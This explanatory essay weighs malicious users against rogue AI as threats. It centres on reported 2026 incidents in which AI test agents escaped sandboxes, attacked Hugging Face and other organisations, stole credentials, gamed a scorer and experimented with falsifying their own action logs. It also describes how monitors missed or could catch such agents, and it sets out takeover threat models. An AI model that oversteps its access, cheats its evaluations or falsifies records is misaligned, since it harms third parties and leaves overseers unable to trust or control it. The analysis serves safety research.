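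AISI's testing gives the best evidence on this argument. In a cybersecurity exercise, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and tasked it with retrieving protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

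In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the exercise in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, as the sceptics would expect, but its justifications for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser extent.

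The sceptics are right that a model's behaviour in a simulation doesn't establish its goals. But a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can do them the same harm as one that intends to. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to rely on as evidence. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in this exercise, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test.

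## What happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person told them to attack it. The agents had the means and opportunity that a threat model for a rogue AI describes, but their motive was to do well on a cybersecurity test. Most of them were working on tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week later.

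### The test and the break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent receives a program with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

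Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct access to the internet. It could install software from an internal package store, which fetched packages from the internet on the agents' behalf. All the agents shared this store. The break-in developed over two months:

- In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other in the store and found a way to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late in the month.
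- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI found that someone had gained an administrator's control of it, rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and resumed testing on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and started a new message board.
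- On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, until Hugging Face shut them out.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing where it came from. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about the package store led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI connected its agents to the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July.

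The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories, many credentials and some private data. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a reconstruction of about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The agents also misused accounts on four other services and had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters by 19 July.

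The agents could have done much more harm with this access. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never reached users. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. If the agents had wanted to spread malicious software, Hugging Face would have been a good place to do it because so many developers download models from there.

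### What the agents were able to do

METR's study of early 2026 had found agents weak at strategy and at anticipating an adversary. In July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some ran large projects. While it was active, one agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The agents developed rules about who could use shared tools and when others should wait. Some risked their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. One concluded "Sacrifice rational" after hesitating because it had a large budget left.

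METR believes the group did things that no single agent of similar ability could have done. The group was also often incompetent. Agents disrupted each other's work and made confident predictions that were wrong. Most of their projects aimed to find a general way to cheat on the test, but by 13 July they still had none.

### Why they did it

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

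(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Many tasks really were impossible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. This is more than 22%, presumably because OpenAI's scorer accepted a flag no matter how the agent got it.

OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal test solutions, but METR found that this seemed to be the main motive for only a minority of the agents it examined. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would also check how they got the flag. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and 97 of them expressed interest in the scorer. This seemed to be the main motive for about 60, while about 30 seemed to mainly want solutions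 or records of other agents' attempts.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include such a check, so an agent could have submitted its flag on the first evening and passed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the whole effort did not improve the agents' scores.

The agents generally knew they were exceeding their instructions, which told them to use only the specified flaw. One noted that the user had authorised an attack on the target server but not on Hugging Face. Another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in. A few refused, and some kept to odd limits. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering, although they would have sent the email from a computer they had broken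 into. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

Many agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small, successful tests of this. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to deceive people. Even so, a falsified record would also mislead a human investigator.

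Learned cheating, the best-documented route to a harmful motive, explains much of this. OpenAI's review found that the research model's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round the rules. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high score. Such probing became more common during training. OpenAI also thinks the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together.

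The agents' narrow goal led many of them to seek access for its own sake as the attack went on. Of the 100 agents METR examined, 66 showed a general interest in acquiring credentials or shared computers, often with no clear idea of how these would help. Some of these agents had budgets that let them run for days, so they had time to use whatever they acquired, and they could share it with other agents.

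### Why nobody stopped them

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it did not run them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. It also fits METR's earlier view that a monitor with access to an agent's reasoning would probably work. But OpenAI made this estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

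OpenAI also had three warnings, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The people who dealt with the July outage did not realise that the message board, which colleagues had noticed weeks earlier, was important. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signals. Better monitors would not have helped if staff had again let the test continue, so OpenAI now expects staff to pause a test if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

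### Limits of the outside investigation

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and they could question OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. These limits excluded the earlier incidents in training, most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of its safeguards. The investigators also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which matters most for judging how dangerous such models are.

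OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

A more serious weakness is that METR left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, but the findings about motives deserve more caution, especially the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people.

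*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how clearly OpenAI told them where to stop.

### Assumptions that failed

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it suspected either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both explanations assume a malicious user, and the company reported the attack to the police as it would any other. It correctly recognised that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it had no reason to think they had done so without a person directing them to.

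OpenAI says the "central threat-model implication" is that organisations should stop assuming a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, proceeds one step at a time, or can go only as fast as people can pay attention and coordinate. It also expects criminals and other attackers to copy the method deliberately.

No human chose the target, but people did set the agents to work on hacking and removed the safeguards that would have stopped them. An incident from 8 May suggests that an agent with an ordinary task might also attempt a break-in. During training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it couldn't reach, so it tried to break through the package store. The attempt failed. The accounting company's coding agent could easily face the same situation if a bug report linked to a file it couldn't open.

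OpenAI had also treated agents as isolated if they had no direct internet access. The package store had its own connection, so an agent that controlled the store could use that connection. The store was a trust boundary, but OpenAI had set it up mainly to make installing software convenient. Anyone who wants to isolate an agent has to consider every system the agent can reach, and everything those systems can reach in turn.

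The assumption that separate runs act separately may be the hardest to replace. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose there were 20,000 and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

If agents share a message board, the first to find a way out can show it to all the others, whereas the developer will probably have only one or two escapes to deal with if the agents can't communicate. The behaviour of one agent also affects the rest. More than 480 of the 533 agents on the board joined the attack, but only about five would have joined if each had independently had a 1% chance of doing so. The agents mostly shared the same weights and could see what their peers were doing, and it is unclear from the data which mattered more.

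OpenAI's most reassuring finding comes from experiments it ran after the incident to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and supporting software that customers use. In the example above, a hundredfold fall would reduce each agent's chance of escaping to one in a million, and the chance of any escape from 86% to about 2%. A developer that ran the test in that example fifty times a year could still expect about one escape. OpenAI describes some of its experiments as preliminary, and a model may behave better in them because it recognises that it is being tested.

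The result also doesn't fully solve the problem, because developers switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do. Such tests therefore need stronger isolation than ordinary use, but OpenAI's tests had weaker monitoring.

### Similar incidents that summer

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that on 20 July OpenAI had described another escape that month, in which a pre-release model got out of a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

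The Hugging Face disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had been able to reach two of them by then, and neither had noticed the break-in. The table compares these cases with OpenAI's, using the companies' own accounts and METR's.

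| Model | Route to the internet | What it did | Did it recognise that the target was real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke out through previously unknown flaws | Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face | Yes, and many noted that it was outside their task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Left open by mistake | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | Yes, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise |
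| Claude Mythos 5 | Left open by mistake | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database | It saw the signs but argued them away |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Left open by mistake | Broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Eventually, and then it stopped |

In July, Anthropic considered its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they had no internet access, so they could reasonably have mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It also stressed that its models, unlike OpenAI's, had used an open route, and that the newest of the three had stopped on its own.

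Anthropic withdrew much of this in its later assessment. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the internet was real, its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most of the reruns. Anthropic now thinks the incidents happened because the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

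Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. OpenAI relies heavily on similar monitoring, which would have worked on agents that openly described their targets as out of bounds. It may be much less effective on a model whose reasoning wrongly concludes that its actions are harmless.

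Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its cases and no attempt to hide evidence. In a fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. OpenAI also lists hard tasks with no safe way to stop among the causes of its incident.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its exercise, so a broken sandbox can't explain the model's unauthorised actions there.

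### Rogue AI, misconfiguration or cheating?

The agents in the Hugging Face incident count as adversaries because they pursued a goal that conflicted with OpenAI's and worked around its defences. Willison's title calls the incident an "accidental attack", and OpenAI certainly did not intend it, but "accident" suggests that correcting the faulty settings would have been enough. OpenAI blocked the known route when it rebuilt the package store, and agents found another within two days. Misconfiguration explains Anthropic's cases better, since Claude did not have to break out of anything, but Anthropic no longer thinks that explanation is sufficient.

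OpenAI's explanation that the agents were trying to cheat has the most evidence behind it. Developers have known for a decade that AI systems exploit flawed scoring, and nothing in the published evidence suggests that these agents had a hidden long-term goal. The incident is therefore weak evidence for the deceptive alignment that worries Shah and colleagues most. It does show that an AI system can do serious damage without being deceptively aligned, now that agents are skilled enough to break into another company's servers to cheat.

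OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. Whether the agents were rogue depends on which of their goals one considers. OpenAI had set them the goal of passing the test, although not by these means. But they also pursued a goal nobody had set them, collecting credentials for the benefit of a "collective", and in doing so they come close to the definition of a rogue AI.

OpenAI has responded to all three explanations. It is isolating its test environments more strictly, extending its monitoring, and training models to stop and report when a task is broken. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Training against cheating alone would not have been enough, because a model with a worse motive could have left through the same package store.

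## Are malicious users the short-term threat and rogue AI the long-term one?

Anthropic's chief executive described the risks in this order to the US Senate three years before the break-in at Hugging Face. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) divided the risks of AI into three periods. Bias and misinformation were already a problem. Within two to three years, people might be able to misuse AI for large-scale destruction, particularly with biological weapons. The testimony placed loss of control over autonomous systems last, without a date, because most AI systems at the time were "passive" and "merely converse[d] with users".

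The reason for ranking malicious users as the nearer threat is that they lack less than a rogue AI does. Some people already want to kill on a large scale and need only the skill. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that unskilled and disturbed individuals might gain the most from AI (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). A rogue AI would need the ability to do serious harm, enough autonomy to use it, and a harmful aim that nobody gave it, all at once. Developers are working hard to increase ability and autonomy, but none of them wants to create a system with a harmful aim.

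Which threat appears first, which is worse and which deserves effort now are separate questions. People who accept the argument that malicious users are the short-term threat and rogue AI the long-term one often conclude from it that misuse deserves the effort now and that rogue AI would be worse.

### Which threat appears first?

Malicious users were a threat before rogue AI was. Former Boko Haram members say their group began using AI in 2023, when chatbots could do little more than talk. That same year, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Seth Lazar, a professor at the Australian National University, that it could blackmail, threaten and hack him. According to a March commentary in Fortune (2026), most people weren't too worried at the time because they knew the chatbot couldn't really do these things, but now it can.

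In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei had given no date for the threat from rogue AI, but it arrived in the last month of the period he had assigned to misuse. Nobody is known to have carried out the biological attack he worried about, although he had predicted the ability to carry one out, not the attack itself.

One argument against this ordering is that AI systems already have the ability and autonomy to cause serious harm, and have turned out not to need a harmful final aim to do so. Agents whose only aim was to pass a test broke rules and attacked a real company in order to pass. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the change as one from "obviously about to happen" to "has actually happened". Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and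 possibly the last. A columnist in The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) had thought it premature to write about AI as a threat to human survival, but did so after that summer's incidents.

Those who see rogue AI as the longer-term threat can reply that no AI system has yet kept itself running against its developer's wishes. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which over 100 experts helped to prepare, concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real systems and resisting shutdown.

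The July agents clearly had one of these abilities, access to real systems, and made some progress on planning. They showed less of the other abilities. They tried to deceive an automated scorer rather than people, and they escaped notice largely because OpenAI wasn't running its best monitors on the test. No published evidence shows that they resisted a shutdown.

OpenAI cut the agents off from their earlier message board in early July, when it took the compromised package store offline, but the habit of using such boards may have survived in the model's weights. According to OpenAI, the agents that created the next board had gone through training while an earlier one was in use.

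Another reply is that the incidents show cheating without lasting aims. In *Rogue AI*, a September 2026 essay, Furze compares them to a time when he asked Claude to post drafts to his website but forgot to give it the password. Claude opened his browser, requested a login link, found the link in his email and created a new credential with full permissions. Furze had permitted every step but hadn't imagined that Claude would combine them this way. He thinks the larger incidents also involved persistent, literal-minded software and companies with weak security, and concludes that the systems are "working exactly as designed". Ahmed (2026) similarly objects to "going rogue" as a metaphor for models that exceeded limits their makers should have set.

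Furze is right that no published evidence shows a lasting aim, and that talk of rogue AI can distract from companies' responsibility. But Claude used access that Furze had given it, whereas OpenAI's agents used strangers' credentials and often noted that Hugging Face was out of bounds. OpenAI did not design them to do that. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom calls the incident the clearest warning shot so far because of the agency and intelligence involved, neither of which requires a lasting aim.

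Milder forms of misuse therefore appeared about three years before milder forms of rogue AI behaviour. Which severe form would come first is unknown, since nobody has used AI to kill thousands of people and no AI system has permanently escaped control. Computer Weekly reports that the International AI Safety Report found too little evidence to determine when or how systems might become capable of escaping control in this way.

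### Which would be worse?

Amodei's testimony classed threats to humanity as a whole under loss of control, which suggests that rogue AI would be worse than malicious users. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that either threat could be catastrophic with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as hypothetical AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work.

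A misaligned AGI might take control from humanity because power helps with almost any goal. One objection is that moderate power may serve a goal as well as extreme power and take less effort to gain. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a takeover might take a vastly superior system very little effort, and that the system could seek power while also pursuing its goal more directly. Another objection is that an AGI might act on a collection of habits instead of consistently pursuing one goal. They reply that seeking power can itself be a habit, as it is for some people. Neither reply shows that a takeover is likely, and they concede that systems with such habits, or with limited goals, might be less dangerous.

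Misuse is a long-term threat as well as a short-term one. An aligned AGI would do what its controllers want, and they could use it to dominate everyone else. Most of humanity would then lose control to other people rather than to a rogue AI. In 2023, Amodei similarly included the misuse of highly autonomous systems among his long-term risks.

Malicious users seem to pose a greater threat of physical destruction in the near future than rogue AI does. Mark Molyneux of the software company Commvault points out in ITPro's *AI risk decoded* that an AI agent "cannot simply decide to launch a nuclear weapon". It would need people to act for it, or control of suitable machines, while a terrorist can do some of the physical work himself.

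Society can probably do more to limit misuse than to limit rogue AI. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note, misuse depends on who has access, what they want and who is watching them. A sudden takeover by a sufficiently powerful system would leave little chance to correct anything, though a gradual one would leave more.

### Which deserves effort now?

Work on a later threat may still need to start first. Suppose a dangerous kind of misuse is one year away and the defence takes six months to build, while rogue AI is four years away and the defence takes five years. Work on misuse can wait six months, but work on rogue AI should have started a year ago.

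Amodei thought in 2023 that long-term risks were too abstract to approach directly, and that work on more imminent risks would serve as practice. He was partly right, since control evaluations, for example, extend the red-teaming that developers first used against misuse. But testing for misuse risks can itself lead to rogue behaviour, as when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities.

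The deeper difficulty is the "evidence dilemma", a term Shah and colleagues credit to the first International AI Safety Report. For most risks, they recommend that developers "observe and mitigate", which means releasing a technology in stages, watching for harm and then tightening the safeguards that matter. Acting too early can backfire. Shah and colleagues cite the deregulation of airlines, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe, as a sign that some rules do more harm than good.

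This approach doesn't work for severe harms, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Developers then have to prepare without that evidence, knowing that some precautions may prove unnecessary or even harmful.

Shah and colleagues compromise by working now on risks for which they can foresee how the necessary abilities would arise, and deferring more speculative ones, such as new risks from superintelligence. This assumes that AI doesn't improve in sudden large jumps, so that developers can notice a deferred risk before it arrives. Progress can still be fast if safety research speeds up with it.

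They also identified an assumption that could fail, namely that dangerous abilities will arise in leading models from large developers and not from many easily copied components working together. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents together did something that METR believes none of them could have done alone. The assumption still partly held, because the agents ran on leading models, but fifteen months is little time to prepare for dangerous abilities that arise from components working together.

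The evidence dilemma applies to both malicious users and rogue AI. People who want to prioritise misuse can cite its much longer record, but that record consists mostly of fraud, espionage and propaganda. It is probably not a much better guide to mass-casualty attacks than cheating by AI agents is to an AI takeover.

Better records would help with both. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and to investigate the "motives" behind the worst cases and how training produced them. In its March commentary, Fortune noted that AI developers, unlike operators of critical infrastructure, were not obliged to report such incidents or let outsiders investigate.

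### Defences against both adversaries

A defender doesn't always have to choose which adversary to prepare for. The table shows how some common defences apply to the accounting company and the developer of its model.

| Defence | Against a malicious user | Against a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | A thief with the coding agent's key can reach only the invoicing code | So can the agent |
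| Protected weights | Nobody can steal the model and train away its refusals | The model can't easily copy itself elsewhere |
| Monitoring of actions | Catches harmful work that a user requested | Catches harmful work that nobody requested |
| Quick repair of software flaws | Leaves criminals fewer ways in | Leaves the agent fewer ways out of its sandbox |
| Filters on users' requests | Block some openly harmful requests | Do little, because the request is harmless |

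To protect weights, Shah and colleagues recommend limiting how many people can access them alone, and building interfaces that let researchers work on a model without handling its weights. Those interfaces also have to restrict AI agents that do research inside the company, because otherwise a model could still copy itself even if human thieves can't reach the weights.

After the July attack, OpenAI still considers limited permissions, isolation and strong authentication essential, but warns against relying on any one of them. It recommends several independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat them all.

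Resistance to jailbreaks can also help against a rogue AI. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that many alignment methods use helper models to train or check the main model. If the main model can exploit a helper's weaknesses, as a malicious user exploits a chatbot's, those methods fail.

Filters on requests are the clearest exception. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) observes that nobody could have filtered out bad instructions in the July attack "because the instructions were fine". OpenAI gives a more innocent example from training, in which the request also contained nothing a filter would have flagged. An agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had administrator powers, used them to give itself the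 same powers, and changed the time.

A classifier that checks the model's output is more useful. OpenAI found that the safeguards it normally runs for customers would have flagged the dangerous output in the hacking test, even though it had built them to stop malicious users.

### When control makes misuse easier

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that its success could make catastrophic misuse more likely, because an aligned system would be predictable enough to help someone, such as a would-be dictator, carry out a long and complicated plan. They couldn't rely on a system that abandons the plan to pursue its own ends.

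The argument concerns a system that shares the goals of a group, A. If A contains only the system's owners, those goals may give no weight to anyone else's interests. If A contains everyone whose interests matter morally, the conflict between A and outsiders disappears in principle. In practice, many alignment techniques can serve almost any goal. Developers use human ratings to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but someone who controls the weights can undo this by training on different ratings. They can also use representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, to make the model more or less honest.

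Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine several ways to ease the conflict:

- Partial alignment might prevent a takeover without making a system obedient enough for an elaborate crime. A system that keeps the goals it had after training is less useful to a new owner than one that adopts whatever goals its owner has. But if people's goals change and the system's don't, it may become misaligned.
- A very capable system might resist misuse if that were one of its goals. However, customers want assistants that do as they ask, and safety researchers want systems that accept correction. A thief could "correct" such a system too.
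- Robustness research aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar inputs, including jailbreaks. It gives nobody an obvious new means of control, though it could also make bad goals harder to change.
- Some policies should reduce both risks, or at least reduce one without increasing the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call these "uniform improvements". They include less competitive racing, independent risk assessments, clearer liability and checks on customers' identities.

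Publishing a model's weights helps independent safety researchers and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but it also gives malicious users a copy they can alter.

The argument is more convincing for AGI than for current models, whose faults offer little protection against misuse. When the model invented results in the 2025 espionage campaign, the spies checked its work. Leaving models less aligned would also make them worse for honest users. The conflict is a good reason to protect weights and verify customers, not to do less alignment research.

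### The analysis that commercial models refused

Safeguards against malicious users can also obstruct defenders. After the July attack, Hugging Face first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models. This meant sending the models large amounts of the attackers' real commands and malicious code. The providers blocked these requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

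Hugging Face turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days, and neither the attackers' data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the choice of GLM-5.2 attracted even more attention than the attack. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Randolph Barr, head of security at Cequence Security, said he found the choice ironic, given how many cyberattacks originate in China.

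In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* uses it to challenge AI companies that portray open models as dangerous and their own as safe. The challenge is fair, but an attacker could use the same open model to write malicious commands instead of analysing them. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

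The safeguards failed here because they screened the material without information about who had sent it. Suppose defenders send 900 requests containing attack code and attackers send 100. A filter that can't distinguish between them must either obstruct the defenders or help the attackers. Developers can avoid much of this problem by verifying defenders in advance. OpenAI does this through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, but it added Hugging Face only after the attack.

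Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an incident. That is easier for a company that hosts AI models than for one that sells accounting software. The accounting company would probably do better to apply for verified access before it is attacked.

### How should a limited budget be divided?

Even someone who thinks one threat is much worse shouldn't necessarily spend the whole budget on it, because the most effective measures usually come first and later ones achieve less. Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff, and every ten people assigned to a threat halve the harm to expect from it. If H_m and H_r are the expected harms from misuse and rogue AI without any defences, and x people work on misuse, then

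remaining harm = H_m × 2^(−x/10) + H_r × 2^(−(100 − x)/10)

If misuse would cause eight times as much harm as rogue AI, the first 30 people should work on misuse, which would reduce its harm to the same level as rogue AI's. The other 70 should then be divided equally, leaving 65 people on misuse and 35 on rogue AI. Assigning all 100 people to misuse would make sense only if it were about a thousand times as harmful. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever each additional person achieves less than the one before.

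Defences that reduce harm from both malicious users and rogue AI, such as limited permissions and protected weights, should usually take priority because they are worth more than equally effective defences against only one. Which threat people expect first matters mainly for allocating the rest of the budget.

Someone who accepts that malicious users are the short-term threat and rogue AI the long-term one would spend most of the remaining resources on classifiers, customer verification and biological safeguards, and keep a smaller group working on problems that take years, such as detecting hidden goals. Someone who thinks this ordering no longer holds would move staff to isolating tests and monitoring agents inside the company, where a rogue AI could act before release. ITPro reports that OpenAI has already scrapped plans for a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it had become harder to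 monitor.

Sceptics would spend more on ordinary security. Furze cites a British regulator's analysis of 215 data breaches by insiders in education, only 5% of which involved sophisticated techniques. Daniel Card, a security consultant, told ITPro that AI makes basic security more important. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would favour governance and other uniform improvements, and be wary of simply increasing funding for alignment research.

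The accounting company would set almost the same budget whichever view it took. It can't change the model's goals, but limited permissions, careful review and good logs protect it whether its engineer or its agent causes the trouble. The developer has a harder choice because only it can retrain the model and study its internals. If it puts off research into the model's goals until misuse is under control, its customers can't do that research instead.
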